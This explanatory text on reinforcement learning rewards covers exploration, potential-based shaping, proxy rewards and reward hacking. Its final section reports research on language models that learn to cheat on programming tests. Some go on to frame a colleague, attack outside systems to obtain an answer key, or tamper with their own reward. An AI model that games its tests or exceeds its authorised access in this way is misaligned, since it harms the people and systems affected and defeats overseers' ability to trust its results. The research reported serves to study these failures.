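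Novelty bonuses brought the first real progress, and RND reached an average of 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge. But a bonus for prediction error can attract an agent to anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static, which it never learns to predict. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives a bonus for learning progress instead, so the agent stops getting a bonus for noise it can't learn to predict. Its agent played the game with some success within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

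*First return, then explore* (2020) attributes the remaining failures to two faults. In "detachment", the agent forgets how to get back to a promising place. In "derailment", it takes exploratory actions on the way back to such a place and never arrives. Go-Explore, the method proposed in this paper and the 2019 one, keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached. The agent picks one, returns to it without exploring, and only then explores from there.

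Go-Explore's archive has to group some screens into cells, treating each cell as one place. When the cells were based on knowledge of the game, Go-Explore averaged 666,474 points, and its best run passed 18 million and solved 1,441 levels. *TopoExplore* (2026) lists this knowledge as the level, the room, the keys held and a rough position. Without that knowledge, Go-Explore averaged about 44,000 points, so most of the score depended on a person specifying which differences between screens mattered.

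A newer method no longer needs such cells. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run many copies of the game side by side. Each copy plays random actions for a short stretch. Any copy that loses a life restarts from the current winner, which is the surviving copy with the most points or, in a tie, the most novel screen. This search produces good runs but no policy. A second phase trains a policy by starting it near the end of a good run and moving the starting point back as it improves. These are the average scores they report for methods without game-specific cells, including MEME, a stronger descendant of the early novelty-bonus agents:

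| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,945 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 101,972 |

Exploration failed when the search stopped using novelty to choose the winner. The search also had to treat any negative reward in Pitfall as a death, which gave it information about the game beyond the score. Training a policy on the good runs took far more computing than finding them.

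Both Go-Explore and the new method rely on resetting the game to an earlier point. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this kind of access a local simulator, and a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have it. Agents that have to play each game through from the start are still much weaker. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) presents an agent called Wayfarer, which learns from a single continuous stream of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer beat the other agents tested in the paper but did not beat the human reference score. None of the agents scored above zero in Pitfall.

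Wayfarer addresses credit assignment as well as exploration. It learns "options", or longer behaviours such as going right and down a ladder, and chooses between them as if each were a single action. It learns them from a reward for changes in slowly varying features of its observations, without using the game's score. Reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 ordinary decisions but only a handful of options, so the credit is divided among far fewer choices. In Private Eye, a detective game, a single option reached a gun that is about 600 correct decisions away.

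### Where sparse rewards have been enough

Mhammedi and Cohan also trained a simulated robot hand to open a door, drive a nail with a hammer and carry a ball to a target, with a reward only for finishing. The final policies, working from camera images, succeeded in 98%, 100% and 95% of attempts. The initial search could reset the simulator and earned an extra point for touching the handle, hammer or ball. With that help, it found a way to drive the nail after about 27,000 frames on average, compared with hundreds of millions of frames for each Atari game.

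Intermediate rewards can greatly reduce the number of tries an agent needs. Suppose a task has three stages, and an agent gets through each by luck once in 1,000 tries. If only the last stage gives a reward, the agent needs about a billion tries to reach it, because the odds multiply. If every stage gives a reward, and the agent masters each stage before going on to the next, the tries add up instead, to about 3,000 plus whatever practice the mastery takes.

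The best-known success of this kind is in Minecraft, where a player who wants a diamond must first collect wood, make tools from it, mine stone and iron, and make better tools. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), was the first to collect diamonds from scratch, without human examples. Its designers rewarded it for the diamond and for earlier milestones, such as the first log and the first iron pickaxe. It also practised inside a model of the game that it learned from its own experience. Every transition could improve the model's predictions, including the great majority that earned no reward. Even so, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the diamond task only occasionally.

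Its successor, Dreamer 4, got diamonds without playing the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learned from recorded play and then practised in its learned model of the game. The recordings showed where the useful parts of the game were, so the agent didn't have to find them by chance.

A sparse reward can also be enough if the agent often succeeds from the start. In self-play, which the chess and Go program AlphaZero used, the opponent is always about as good as the agent, so the agent keeps winning some games as it improves. A language model trained on human text may already be able to solve some of the problems when its reinforcement learning begins. The robot with the toy box had no such advantage, so its designer would probably have to add rewards for intermediate steps.

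## Extra rewards that speed learning without changing the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely balance won't reach a distant goal by luck, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned rewards during the half of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty during the other half.

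In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a robot footballer with the same problem. Its designers wanted it to score but also rewarded it for getting the ball, and it learned to vibrate against the ball without ever trying to score.

In both cases the extra reward was what Abel and colleagues call a breadcrumb, and was not part of the task. But the agent maximised the sum of the breadcrumbs and the task reward.

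Adding rewards to help an agent learn the same task is called shaping, a term from animal training. Someone teaching a dog to fetch slippers might first reward it for going into the closet, and later only for picking up the slippers. The trainer can stop rewarding the first step once the dog has learned it, but a fixed reward function keeps rewarding it.

### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. For the bicycle, it could measure closeness to the goal. Each transition then earns an extra

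F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens to every later potential except the last. After N steps, all that remains is

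γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as γᴺ does. If the run ends, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Either way, the extras add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Every policy's value from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including the imperfect ones a learner passes through.

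We can check this on a bicycle with only two places to be, Far and Near. From Far it can ride to Near. From Near it can ride back to Far or on to the goal, which earns 10 and ends the run. Nothing else earns a reward, and γ = 0.9. A naive designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A more careful one uses potentials of 1 for Far, 4 for Near and 0 for the goal, so the extras are:

- Far to Near: 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6
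- Near to Far: 0.9 × 1 − 4 = −3.1
- Near to the goal: 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4

These are the returns from Far:

| Behaviour | Original reward | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 9 | 14.7 | 8 |
| Ride one lap, then to the goal | 7.29 | 14.9 | 6.29 |
| Ride back and forth for ever | 0 | 15.8 | −1 |

The naive bonus reverses the order. The potential lowers every return by exactly 1, the potential of Far.

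The extra reward has to depend on the successor state. The penalty for leaving Near is 3.1 or 4, depending on where the bicycle goes, so a reward based on the current state alone can't express it. A reward based on the state and action works only if the designer knows where each action leads, or how likely each result is.

### When the guarantee holds

The potential of the final state has to be zero, which designers can easily forget. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with zero potential and γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the worthless exit and 109 for the good one. The run ends at the exit, so no later transition subtracts the potential.

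If the designer cuts a run off after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the state where it stops must also count as zero for that run. The state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward other than a difference of potentials makes a worse policy look best in some environment. Apart from adding such a difference, the only change that is safe in every environment is multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

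A designer who knows the environment can choose from a wider range of bonuses. If the naive bonus were 1 instead of 3, riding straight to the goal would return 10.9 and circling 5.3, so the bonus would do no harm. But if the goal were worth only 2, with the same bonus, riding straight would return 3.7, less than circling, and the bicycle would circle again. Without knowing the rewards and transition probabilities, the designer can't tell which case applies.

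Novelty bonuses aren't differences of fixed potentials, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they preserve the optimal policy. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that an agent can pursue such a bonus at the expense of the task, and that researchers have developed potential-based versions to prevent this.

### What a bad potential costs

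A potential can't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder to find. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows why by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its initial estimates for the actions in each state are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents change their estimates by the same amount at every step, so the estimates always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for all the actions in a state, any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates will treat both agents identically.

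The potential is a first guess at how good each state is, and the ideal guess is the state's value under the best policy. With that potential, the best action has an average shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so an agent can tell good actions from bad ones by looking one step ahead. Designers don't know these values, but they can often estimate them. In one of the grids that Klassen describes, each step gives a reward of -1 and a move goes the intended way about 80% of the time, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

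Wiewiora points out that if the initial estimates are too low, the agent may need exponentially many steps to find the goal even once.

Even the ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a 25 by 25 grid. The agent quickly learned a good route when its estimates started at 0, but hadn't settled on one after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. When estimates start at −1, almost every action turns out better than expected, so the agent sticks with the first ones it happens to take. When they start at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try each one several times.

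This can go wrong for the robot that had to put twenty toys in a box. It receives a reward of 1 when the last toy goes in, which ends the run. The obvious potential is the number of toys in the box. With γ = 0.9 and one toy per step, the robot receives 0.9 for the first toy and 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1 for the eleventh. For the last toy it receives 1 − 19 = −18, because the final potential is zero.

None of this changes the best policy. Leaving the box one toy short for ever gives a reward of −1.9 per step, for a total of −19, while finishing gives a total of −18. But an agent whose estimates start at zero will at first avoid the last toy, because any action it hasn't tried looks better than −18.

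Müller and Kudenko derive conditions that prevent this. If the estimates start at zero and only the goal earns a reward, the potentials should stay between zero and the goal's reward. Dividing the toy count by 20 keeps them in that range, and the last toy then earns 0.05. The eleventh toy still earns slightly less than zero, because discounting reduces a large potential by more than one toy adds. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially. If each toy doubles the potential, every toy before the last earns 0.8 times the potential the robot already has, which is always positive.

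A rough potential can still help a lot. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential in Mountain Car, where a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build momentum. The agent received a reward of −1 for every step. Speed is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction, but the agent still learned to solve the task reliably. Shaping worked best when they also shifted the potential by a constant to offset the penalty for each step. With badly chosen shifts, the agent didn't learn to solve the task reliably.

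### Rewards for agents with limits

Potential-based shaping preserves the designer's ranking of policies. But an agent with little memory or a short lifetime may never learn a policy near the top of that ranking, and a reward that ranks policies differently might lead it to behave better.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a search problem, which later became the subject of Sorg's 2011 thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*. The designer has a score F for the agent's whole history, including the time it spends learning. The designer picks the reward r that makes the average score highest:

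r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the history of an agent that learns from r

The average is over the environments the agent might face. The designer's own score is one candidate for r, but it isn't necessarily the best.

Singh and colleagues think of evolution as the designer. In one experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Its score is the number of meals, so drinking adds nothing to it directly. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised thirst, as did every other one that beat the best reward based on meals alone. The penalty had to be small, because with a large one the agent kept drinking and ate too little.

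A Q-learning agent rewarded only for eating would eventually have learned that drinking makes eating possible. With the penalty for thirst, agents did not have to learn this within one lifetime. Each agent still had to learn where the food and water were, since their locations changed from one environment to the next.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) studies agents with other limits. In one experiment, a bird looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and it has no record of where it has looked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

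The researchers searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird hadn't done recently. The second reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps. The best mixture had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the second reward.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
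|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded with the best mixture | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers which corridors it has searched | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The reward that matched the designer's goal exactly did far worse than no reward at all. The bird planned as if it could see everything that mattered, so it couldn't work out that it should try another corridor. The mixture compensated by putting the missing memory into the reward. Its second part depends on the bird's history, so it isn't a Markov reward on what the bird can see.

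The benefit disappears once the agent is no longer limited. In a companion experiment, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Eight steps were enough to reach a worm from anywhere. A bird that planned at least eight steps ahead did best with the designer's own reward, and other rewards helped only when it planned fewer steps.

So a designer has to consider whether the agent will become more capable. If the bird acquired a memory, the mixture would still reward it mostly for variety, and it would have little reason to go straight to the worm. A potential-based reward is less useful to a weak agent, but it would remain safe if the agent became stronger.

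Finding the mixture also required simulating many agents in the environment, which is often impractical for a designer. A good reward may carry over to other environments, though. Sorg and colleagues tuned one in a grid with a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. The reward included a penalty for going where the agent's predictions were poor. In a different grid, where a fan blew the agent off course, the same reward led to 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 for the designer's own reward and 0.0806 for one tuned for that grid.

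### Treating failures as successes

Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn more from a sparse reward without adding to that reward. It applies to agents that can pursue many goals, where the policy takes the current goal as an input and the reward is 1 for reaching it.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug to a mark on a table, and the mug stops 20 centimetres to the left. Every reward in that run is zero. But if the mark had been 20 centimetres to the left, the same movements would have been a complete success. So the learner stores the run twice:

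1. It keeps the run with the original goal and its zero rewards.
2. It makes a copy with the goal changed to the place where the mug stopped, and recalculates the rewards. The last one is now 1.

It then trains on both. The copy is a correct record of how to push a mug to that spot. As the robot learns to reach more spots, a neural network can generalise to the ones in between, including the mark. The reuse method for reward machines similarly works out what reward a move would have earned at a different stage of the task.

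Researchers at OpenAI introduced the modern form in 2017 and called it hindsight experience replay. They used it to train robot arms to push, slide and pick up objects using rewards that indicated only success or failure.

The robot can learn only about goals it has reached. If it never touches the mug, every relabelled run trains it to leave the mug where it is. On a combination lock, an agent that reaches the third position learns how to return there, but relabelling doesn't help it decide what to try next.

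Relabelling can also mislead an agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent tries to cross thin ice 100 times while pursuing another goal, and reaches the far bank 50 times and falls in 50 times. If the goal of each run is then changed to the place where it ended, all 50 runs with the goal "far bank" are successes, and the 50 falls have the goal "in the water". From the relabelled runs alone, the agent would conclude that crossing the ice always gets it to the far bank.

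### Rewards written by language models

Writing a good shaping reward takes time and knowledge of the task, so designers have started to use language models to do it. In 2023, a system called Eureka had a language model write reward functions as program code. It repeatedly trained agents with these functions and gave the results back to the model, which revised the code. Singh and colleagues also searched for an optimal reward, but their program tried all 3,240 candidates, while Eureka's language model proposed plausible ones.

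*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence from the designer that describes the finished task, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", instead of code written by a model. CLIP, a pre-trained model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, scores each camera image against the sentence. The score also goes down if the image looks like the start of the run. This takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about two seconds when a model first describes the image in words.

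One test used images from successful runs of simulated robots to check whether the score rises as a task progresses. The score rose on 72% of the steps from one stage to the next, compared with 67% for the best method based on descriptions. Although it missed progress on more than a quarter of the steps, adding the reward to hand-written ones led to faster learning and higher success rates than the hand-written rewards alone.

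Zhang and colleagues call their score a potential, but the guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover the way they use it. Besides a base reward, the agent receives at every step

0.5 × σ(Φ) × (1 + any increase in Φ since the last step)

where σ(Φ) rises smoothly from about 0 to about 1 and equals ½ when the score is 0.7. Like the bicycle's reward, this formula pays for progress and takes nothing back for a retreat. It also pays the agent for staying where it is. With the drawer held nearly open at a score of 0.7, the agent earns 0.25 per step, which is worth 25 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. If opening the drawer fully earned 1 and ended the run, the agent would do better to stop just short. If runs have a fixed length and continue after success, the temptation goes away, because a fully open drawer earns more per step.

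The designer could instead use the same score as the potential Φ in γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with a final potential of zero. Errors in the score could then slow learning but couldn't change which policy is best. This works only if the designer has a correct reward to add this term to. When a language model writes the whole reward, as in Eureka, its code also defines the task, so any mistake in the code becomes part of what the agent is trained to do.

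## Misaligned rewards and reward hacking

A mistake in the reward does the most damage when the agent learns well, because the agent then becomes good at whatever behaviour was mistakenly rewarded.

Suppose a run of a boat-racing game lasts at most 100 steps, with no discounting. The finish line is 60 steps from the start, and crossing it gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The boat can also circle in a lagoon near the start, hitting a target every 5 steps for a reward of 1 each time. The designer wants the boat to finish the race.

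| Behaviour | Return | Finishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Race straight to the line | 10 | At step 60 |
| Circle for 40 steps, then race | 18 | At step 100 |
| Circle for all 100 steps | 20 | Never |

Under the best policy, the boat never finishes. If the designer raises the prize to 15, circling and then racing returns 23, so the boat finishes, but only on the last possible step.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress. They assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats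 and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't based on a potential. This describes the effect fairly, but basing the reward on a potential wouldn't have been enough to fix it. If the targets were the only source of points, there was no underlying ranking of policies to preserve, and a potential-based reward would have ranked all policies equally.

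### When a proxy is hackable

In the race, the reward used in training is a proxy for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare such a proxy with a true reward that ranks policies as the designer would. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π' such that

J_proxy(π') > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π') < J_true(π)

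In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The definition doesn't require that any agent would make the change. It also allows ties, so a proxy can give two policies the same return even when the designer prefers one, as long as it never reverses the designer's preference.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The three numbers in each pair of brackets are the rewards for the three rooms, in that order:

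| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Comparison that the proxy reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | No | None |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Yes | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | No | None |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Yes | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

In this three-room example, leaving one room out of the reward does no harm, but leaving out two does. Rewarding all three rooms equally is fine unless the kitchen matters more than the other two combined.

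These answers hold only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If it can also act at random, the first proxy, which leaves out the kitchen, is hackable too. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it switches to cleaning just the attic on a random half of all days, and nothing on the other days, both returns are 0.5, so the proxy return rises while the true return falls.

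### Why useful proxies are almost always hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment once all stochastic policies are allowed. If two rewards are unhackable, and neither gives all policies the same value, then they rank all policies identically. A useful proxy therefore can't be a simplified version of the true reward. It has to agree with it on every comparison, as it does if the designer has only multiplied the true reward by a positive number or added a difference of potentials. (The paper's abstract says that one of the two rewards must be constant, but the theorem also allows this case of identical rankings.)

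The reason is again that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. Plot each policy by the discounted time it spends on each action in each state, as we did for the museum robot. Each reward then has a direction in which value rises fastest. Let p be an arrow of length 1 in the proxy's direction and t an arrow of length 1 in the true reward's direction. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Now take a small step in the direction p − t. The two returns change in proportion to

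- proxy: p · (p − t) = 1 − c
- true: t · (p − t) = c − 1

Unless c is exactly 1, the proxy return rises and the true return falls. There is always a policy to step to, because a policy that gives every action some probability can shift those probabilities slightly in any direction. (Some directions on the plot are impossible for every policy, and we ignore them. Rewards that differ by a potential differ only in those directions.)

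The same picture shows why a hackable proxy can be useful for a while. An agent that increases the proxy return as steeply as possible moves along p, and the true return changes in proportion to c. If c is positive, both returns rise. The true return can fall later, when the agent reaches a limit and has to give up one thing to get more of another.

Suppose a robot has an hour for cleaning. An hour in the kitchen is worth 2 to its owner and an hour in the attic is worth 1, but the proxy has these numbers the wrong way round. The robot starts idle and improves its proxy return by the steepest route:

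| Stage | Kitchen | Attic | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 |
| The hour is first full | 20 min | 40 min | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End of training | 0 min | 60 min | 2 | 1 |

A designer who checked the robot halfway through training would have seen both returns going up.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the 2022 theorem to agents that have the right reward but plan with a wrong model of the environment. Its proof compares the directions in which two value functions increase, and the earlier theorem follows as a special case. Reversed rankings are nearly unavoidable for these agents too, so a correct reward isn't enough if the agent evaluates it using a wrong model.

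### Fewer policies, or less optimisation

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds under two natural restrictions to policies that an agent is likely to end up with. One keeps only policies whose return is close to the best, and the other keeps only policies that are nearly deterministic. The proof still works because both sets contain policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

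Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does help. Suppose the designer gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses some comparison between two policies on the list. The two policies tie just before the reversal, and if the designer stops there, the proxy has lost a distinction without reversing any. This is impossible when all stochastic policies are allowed, because even the slightest change in the reward vector's direction reverses some comparison.

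*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the small correction that the policies on the list must not all lie on one line in the plot. If B lies on the line between A and C, any reward that makes A and B tie also makes C tie with them.

In practice, this guarantee is of little use to a designer. Some unhackable proxy exists, but finding it requires knowledge of the true reward. Many learning methods also go through stochastic policies before reaching their final one.

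Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, even though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They therefore treat hackability as a warning that hacking is possible, and conclude that designers must prevent it by restricting the policies or limiting the optimisation.

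A less strict definition, from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and defines it as hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The dishwashing case counts only if maximising the proxy makes the robot worse than whatever it was replacing. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw proposed a remedy based on this definition, in which the agent pursues the proxy while staying close to the reference behaviour.

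The boat race illustrates the effect of such a limit. Suppose human players finish in nine runs out of ten and circle in the tenth. An agent that maximises the score never finishes. An agent that copies a run chosen at random from the higher-scoring half of human runs circles in one run out of five and finishes in the other four. This second agent is a quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximising reward. It limits the harm because no behaviour becomes more than twice as common as it was among people. But the limit also prevents the agent from using any faster racing line that no human has tried.

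### More capable agents and sudden failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when agents become better at pursuing a wrong reward. They used four simulated settings: traffic control, COVID response, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these settings, with three kinds of fault. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in only part of the road network. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, and the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

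With five of the nine proxy rewards, the true return fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases, the agent's behaviour also changed suddenly at a certain network size.

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the ramp car never moves and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though one car never completes its commute.

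A weak correlation between the proxy and the true reward doesn't explain these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs per policy and found it positive in most cases, including ones where hacking occurred. Among the environments they tested, the correlation was negative only in the highway task.

They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy with a trusted one from a small or medium-sized network. On at least one task, each detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

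Pan and colleagues chose faulty proxies on purpose, so the result of five out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail. Some of their true rewards are also debatable. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the true reward is the patient's expected cost. Greater ability didn't always hurt. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, and larger networks generally flew better and scored more points. The sudden shifts matter most for a designer, because good results from a small agent may not carry over to a larger one trained on the same reward.

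### How people write rewards

Researchers who design rewards for automated driving have to combine progress, comfort, traffic rules and collisions in one number. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten papers that did this and asked their authors how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that replied had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its learning problem, so readers of the others couldn't tell exactly what the car was supposed to maximise.

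Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same habit in a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. To study its effects, they gave 30 people an hour to train an agent on a version of the food-and-water grid from Singh and colleagues. The participants were mostly doctoral students, and all had research experience or advanced coursework in the field. They knew the true objective was for the agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. They chose the learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

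The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the true objective as the best policy for a reward given simply for being fed. Of the rewards, 83% passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% still passed when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the participants had therefore failed to express the task.

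The commonest cause was a misunderstanding of what the numbers do. In designing their rewards, 83% of participants ranked the four conditions by how good they were, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

Used as a reward, this sensible-looking ranking makes drinking forever the best policy. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step, it can eat on arrival only about 39% of the time. When it can, it eats for about ten steps, for a total reward of roughly 10, then walks back thirsty for nine steps at about −1 each.

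Almost all participants (97%) added something to the plain reward for being fed, although every available algorithm could learn without this shaping.

Trial and error also fitted rewards to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout. Of these, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning. The ranking of rewards under a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking under 0.8. One reward kept the agent fed for between 5,000 and 20,000 of the 400,000 training steps at 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

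The study covers one small grid, and an hour is a short time. But the test was unusually easy in other ways, because the participants had an exact statement of the objective and very few numbers to set.

The drop from 83% to 47% fits an earlier argument by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Designers check a reward against the situations they have in mind, so it may fail in a new one, such as unfamiliar terrain. They propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and be cautious where several intentions would explain it equally well. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives designers a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's stated preferences. According to the paper, the result is unreliable if those preferences don't reflect what the person really believes.

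### Language models that cheat on their tasks

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning on many tasks, especially programming tasks, where the reward often depends on automated tests. If a model passes the tests without solving the problem, training reinforces that behaviour too.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. They had given the model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming environments from the company's production training.

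In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one version, the instructions described the possible cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats, and the instructions didn't mention the cheats. Two of the four then learned to cheat.

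The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Overall, the four worst runs of the first version misbehaved in 4% to 6% of cases, and the runs that learned to cheat in the second version misbehaved in 6% to 13%. Most of the increase in the second version came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which one run misbehaved 65% of the time. Two of the models also misbehaved more after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, a result Anthropic hadn't found. So some of the effect may come from what the models read about cheating, and not from the reward. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* supports this suspicion. It describes a model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, and sometimes found new ways to cheat in new environments, but didn't become more broadly misaligned.

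A larger experiment at Anthropic suggests the opposite, at least when the model has something to gain. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) took a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models and trained it on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving, so ordinary tests of behaviour would have missed most of the problem. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task.

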